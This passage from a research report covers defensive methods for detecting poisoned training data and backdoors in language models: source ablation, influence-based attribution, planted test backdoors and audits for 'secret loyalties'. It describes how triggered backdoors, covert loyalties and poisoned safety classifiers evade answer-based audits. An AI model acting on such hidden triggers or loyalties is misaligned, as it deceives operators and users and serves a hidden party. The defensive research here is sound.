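A small model is trained on all the poison but may respond to it differently than the full-sized model would. Testing the small model could miss a backdoor like Hu and colleagues' malicious command, which was much stronger in their largest model. It could also flag a slant that the full-sized model would lose in fine-tuning, as Graf and colleagues' larger models mostly did.

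### Turning data-quality tests into security tests

Developers already run tests like these to decide which data to use. The Olmo 3 team (Ettinger and colleagues) tried individual sources in annealing runs of 5 to 10 billion tokens. They then combined the promising ones in full runs of 100 billion tokens, over five major rounds.

Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, tested each source at several lengths. They started from a partly annealed 7-billion-parameter model and trained it for between 2.1 and 75 billion more tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero each time. The source supplied 10% of the text and the usual pretraining mix supplied the rest. They compared each run with an equally long run on the usual mix alone:

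*value of the source = error without it − error with it*

The error was usually the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answers.

Short runs sometimes gave the wrong ranking. In the short runs, web text that a model had rephrased improved medical knowledge more than filtered web text did, but in the long runs it helped less. Ostapenko and colleagues suspect that the rephrased text was too repetitive. A security test that uses only a short run could likewise miss a slant that is negligible after 2 billion tokens but substantial after 75 billion, so testing with runs of two or three lengths would be safer.

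To turn this into a security test, a developer has to change the questions, because medical and mathematics exams would not show whether a model favours a supplier's software or a government's account of a protest. The developer should ask about topics on which the supplier, its owners or its likely attackers would gain from changing the model's answers, and record the probabilities of the competing answers as well as the final choice. It should also vary the format of the questions. When Ostapenko and colleagues added exam-style questions to unrelated Wikipedia articles, scores on multiple-choice medical tests rose considerably, but there was no visible effect when the model had to judge possible continuations of a text.

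The number of runs also has to increase. Ostapenko and colleagues trained the comparison model with two random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data, and used one seed for everything else. That may be enough to choose between datasets that differ greatly in value, but planted behaviour can vary far more from run to run, as it did when Hu and colleagues repeated their runs.

Suppose a score varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of *s* points, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *δ* points at the usual 5% significance level. The number of runs needed on each side is about

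*n ≈ 16 × (s / δ)²*

With *s* = 2 and *δ* = 3, the test needs seven runs with the dataset and seven without. One of the 14 already exists, so full repeats would take 130% of the original run's compute. The same test on the small model would take 14%, plus the compute to train it once up to the late phase.

Some developers could estimate *s* from repeated runs they already have. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers of OLMo 2 annealed several copies of each of their larger models on the same data mix, in a different order for each copy, then averaged the copies into one model. Asking each copy the security questions would show how much the answers vary by chance.

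A security test also needs a stricter threshold because it covers many subjects at once. With *s* = 2 and one run on each side, a difference of 5.5 points is significant for a single subject. If the developer tests 1,000 subjects and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, the threshold rises to about 11.5 points. It may be better to use a low threshold in the first round, then retest only the flagged subjects with new seeds. The retest should reproduce a real slant but few of the chance differences.

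### Tracing an output back to its training examples

Source ablation can show that a dataset changed the model, but not which of its 10 million documents were responsible. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The best-known method, influence functions, estimates how that output would change if the developer removed one example and retrained the model.

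Suppose training has reached the point where the average loss over *n* examples is at a minimum. Removing one example moves that minimum slightly, and the weights shift by about

*change in weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g(example)*

Here g(example) is the gradient of the loss on that example. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights move, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on the output gives the change in that loss. Leaving out the constant factor 1/n, the influence of the example is

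*influence = g(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(example)*

where the ᵀ means that the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and added up. A large positive value means that removing the example should make the output less likely.

The exact calculation is impossible for a large model because H is too big. With 1 billion weights, it has 10¹⁸ entries. The simplest approximation leaves H out and compares the two gradients directly. Other methods compress the gradients and estimate H from them. K-FAC builds each layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) also compressed the stored gradients, using up to 20 times less storage than an earlier method, and applied this approach to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

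In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) simplified LoRIF further by leaving out H and using only the last four blocks of the network. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. At that speed, the curated dataset in the running example would take about 11 hours, and a billion documents, roughly the whole run, about 44 days. Longer documents or a larger model would take more time, but the calculation is clearly feasible for a late-stage dataset.

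The accuracy of the estimates is less clear. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that neural networks usually violate the formula's assumptions, since developers rarely train them to a minimum of the loss. To test the methods, they trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For cases that only the model trained on those sentences had learned, they checked whether the methods could find the sentences.

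On average, the influence methods ranked relevant sentences higher. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the best method's top ten sentences contained the pattern, but for facts the figure was at most 35%. For facts learned from Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top sentences found with K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France. In one grammatical test, a keyword search found the right sentences every time, while the best influence method found them 30% of the time.

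Influence estimates can also vary randomly. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that a refined version of K-FAC sometimes gave different results when rerun with the same settings. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effects of removing or reweighting the examples. Sindlinger and colleagues add that influence functions can miss the effects of groups of examples. This matters for poisoning because a backdoor learned from 250 documents would probably survive the removal of any one of them, so the true influence of each could be close to zero.

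### Attribution of planted data

Attribution has found planted data in several experiments, mostly on small datasets. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned. Methods based on weight gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar. A method based on the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples almost perfectly. But the poison rate was 2,000 times that in the running example's curated dataset, and the researchers started from a prompt known to trigger the backdoor.

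Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. To test whether such answers can be traced back to the code, Reddy and colleagues collected them from two models and compared their gradients with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in one model and 60.4% in the other, where guessing would give 50%. Even at 86.5%, an average poisoned document in the running example would rank below about 1.35 million clean ones.

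Other tracing methods search the text without using gradients. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan et al., 2026) starts from malicious code that a user has reported. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour, a code search finds similar training files, and a language model then judges whether each file contains the same behaviour. In tests on 80,000 clean files, usually with 20 poisoned ones, the method identified the poisoned files with consistently high accuracy. *DataDignity* (2026) trained models further on invented encyclopedia-style documents and then traced the models' answers back to them. When the questions were altered, its method ranked the right document in its top ten results more often than the best existing method did, by an average of 13.2 percentage points.

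All these methods need a suspicious output to start from. Developers can sometimes supply one themselves, but not for a behaviour they haven't foreseen and whose trigger they don't know. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of a fine-tuning dataset whose gradients best matched those of a public collection of unsafe answers. Training on the rest reduced the success of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%. A developer could similarly write answers that praise a supplier's products and look for the documents that make such answers more likely.

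### Many poisoning experiments in one training run

Developers could plant harmless backdoors to measure how susceptible their model is to poisoning, but a separate training run for each amount of poisoned data would be expensive. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) instead combined ten unrelated experiments in a single run of 210 billion tokens, using models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The experiments covered memorisation, mathematical reasoning, leaked test questions and poisoning, among other things, and together changed 1.8% of the training data.

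The poisoning experiment, which took up about 0.11% of the run, repeated Zhang and colleagues' earlier backdoors for producing gibberish and revealing the prompt. With the prompt-revealing backdoor, the model again revealed much more of its prompt when the trigger was present. Bordt and Pawelczyk also compared their 1.5-billion-parameter model with an existing model trained on the same schedule without the experiments, and found little difference in general performance.

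Experiments that share a run can affect each other. Before the main run, the researchers tested for this by continuing to train existing checkpoints with the experiments included, and found negligible interactions. But their experiments were deliberately varied, and ten similar backdoors might interfere more, for example if learning one trigger makes the next easier to learn.

A developer could apply this method to the late phase by repeating it once, at 10% of the cost of the original run, with harmless backdoors and slants planted at many doses, each with its own trigger or subject. The developer could then estimate how much poison it takes to affect this model under this learning-rate schedule, and so which amounts its inspections have to catch. The test would not show whether anyone had poisoned the real data. A single run cannot measure variation between seeds, so the developer would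 need to repeat at least the doses near the threshold.

### Secret loyalties and the finished model

Even without a second model for comparison, a developer can study the finished one through its answers or its internal workings. Both approaches are relevant to the most serious thing a poisoner might try to create, a secretly loyal model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines this as a model whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or an executive at the developer.

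The companion summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally. It describes loyalties by how often they are active and how much freedom the model has in serving its principal. They range from a model that performs one fixed action when it sees a trigger, like an ordinary backdoor, to one that looks for opportunities in every conversation and decides for itself how to help the principal. A model that a paid supplier has secretly slanted towards one manufacturer's products would also meet the definition, although it always does the same simple thing.

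Kwon and colleagues consider the threat serious because researchers have already trained open models to have simple secret loyalties that evaded audits based on the models' answers. They also cite a deployed model, identified in the summary as Grok 4, that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, said the behaviour was unintended. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models could not yet scheme independently for a principal, but might be able to soon.

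Kwon and colleagues argue that developers can address the threat of secret loyalties because a loyalty has to favour someone in particular. A developer can list the governments, companies and people most likely to want a model that secretly favours them, then compare how the model treats each one with how it treats a similar party. For example, the developer could ask the model to review the same contract twice, changing only the bidder's name. If the model consistently overlooks problems for one bidder, the developer has reason to investigate. However, questioning a model does not always reveal a secret loyalty.

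Developers can also look for the same difference in the model's internal activity. The summary suggests checking whether one party affects the model's decisions differently from similar parties, but warns that such an effect may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about that party. A checkpoint from before the late phase could help distinguish the two. Reddy and colleagues describe earlier work that compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found features that predicted and controlled broadly harmful behaviour. A developer could make the same comparison across the late phase, although thousands of harmless features would probably change too.

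The tools for these tests can also be compromised. The summary cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier. A language model used to grade the answers should not have been trained on the dataset under test.

### Why unknown triggers remain difficult

Source ablation works well for detecting a broad slant, because models trained with and without the dataset answer ordinary questions differently. Banerjee and Aarne consider broad political bias the least worrying kind of model subversion because it is fairly easy to detect, though they note that it is harder to remove than to detect.

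The same tests detect almost nothing if the effect depends on a rare trigger, because the two models behave alike on every prompt without it. Adding seeds or questions only confirms this. Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. A string of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 125 trillion possibilities, which would take about four years to test at a million prompts per second. A tester is much more likely to hit the trigger if it is an ordinary phrase. If it appears in one of every 10,000 realistic prompts, 30,000 prompts would have a 95% chance of including it, although the tester would still have to notice that the response was wrong.

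Searching the dataset may work better, because most known attacks put the trigger in the training text. After a source ablation, the developer could run both models over the dataset and look for documents to which the model trained on it assigns unusually high probability compared with the other model. Banaei and colleagues found that this kind of comparison detects documents much more reliably when they are repeated in the training data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 6% of the scientific papers that had appeared once and 79% of those that had appeared eight times. If 250 documents that teach the same behaviour act somewhat like copies of each other, they should be easier to detect too.

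At those rates, the comparison would flag about 100,000 clean documents and 200 poisoned ones, and reading 1,500 of the flagged documents would give a 95% chance of finding poison. Running both models over the dataset would cost less than 1% of the original run, plus the 10% for the ablation. The detection estimate is extrapolated from exact copies, and in practice templates and other repetitive clean text would also score highly. The comparison would also fail against the inductive backdoors that Banerjee and Aarne describe, where a model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from training text that contains neither.
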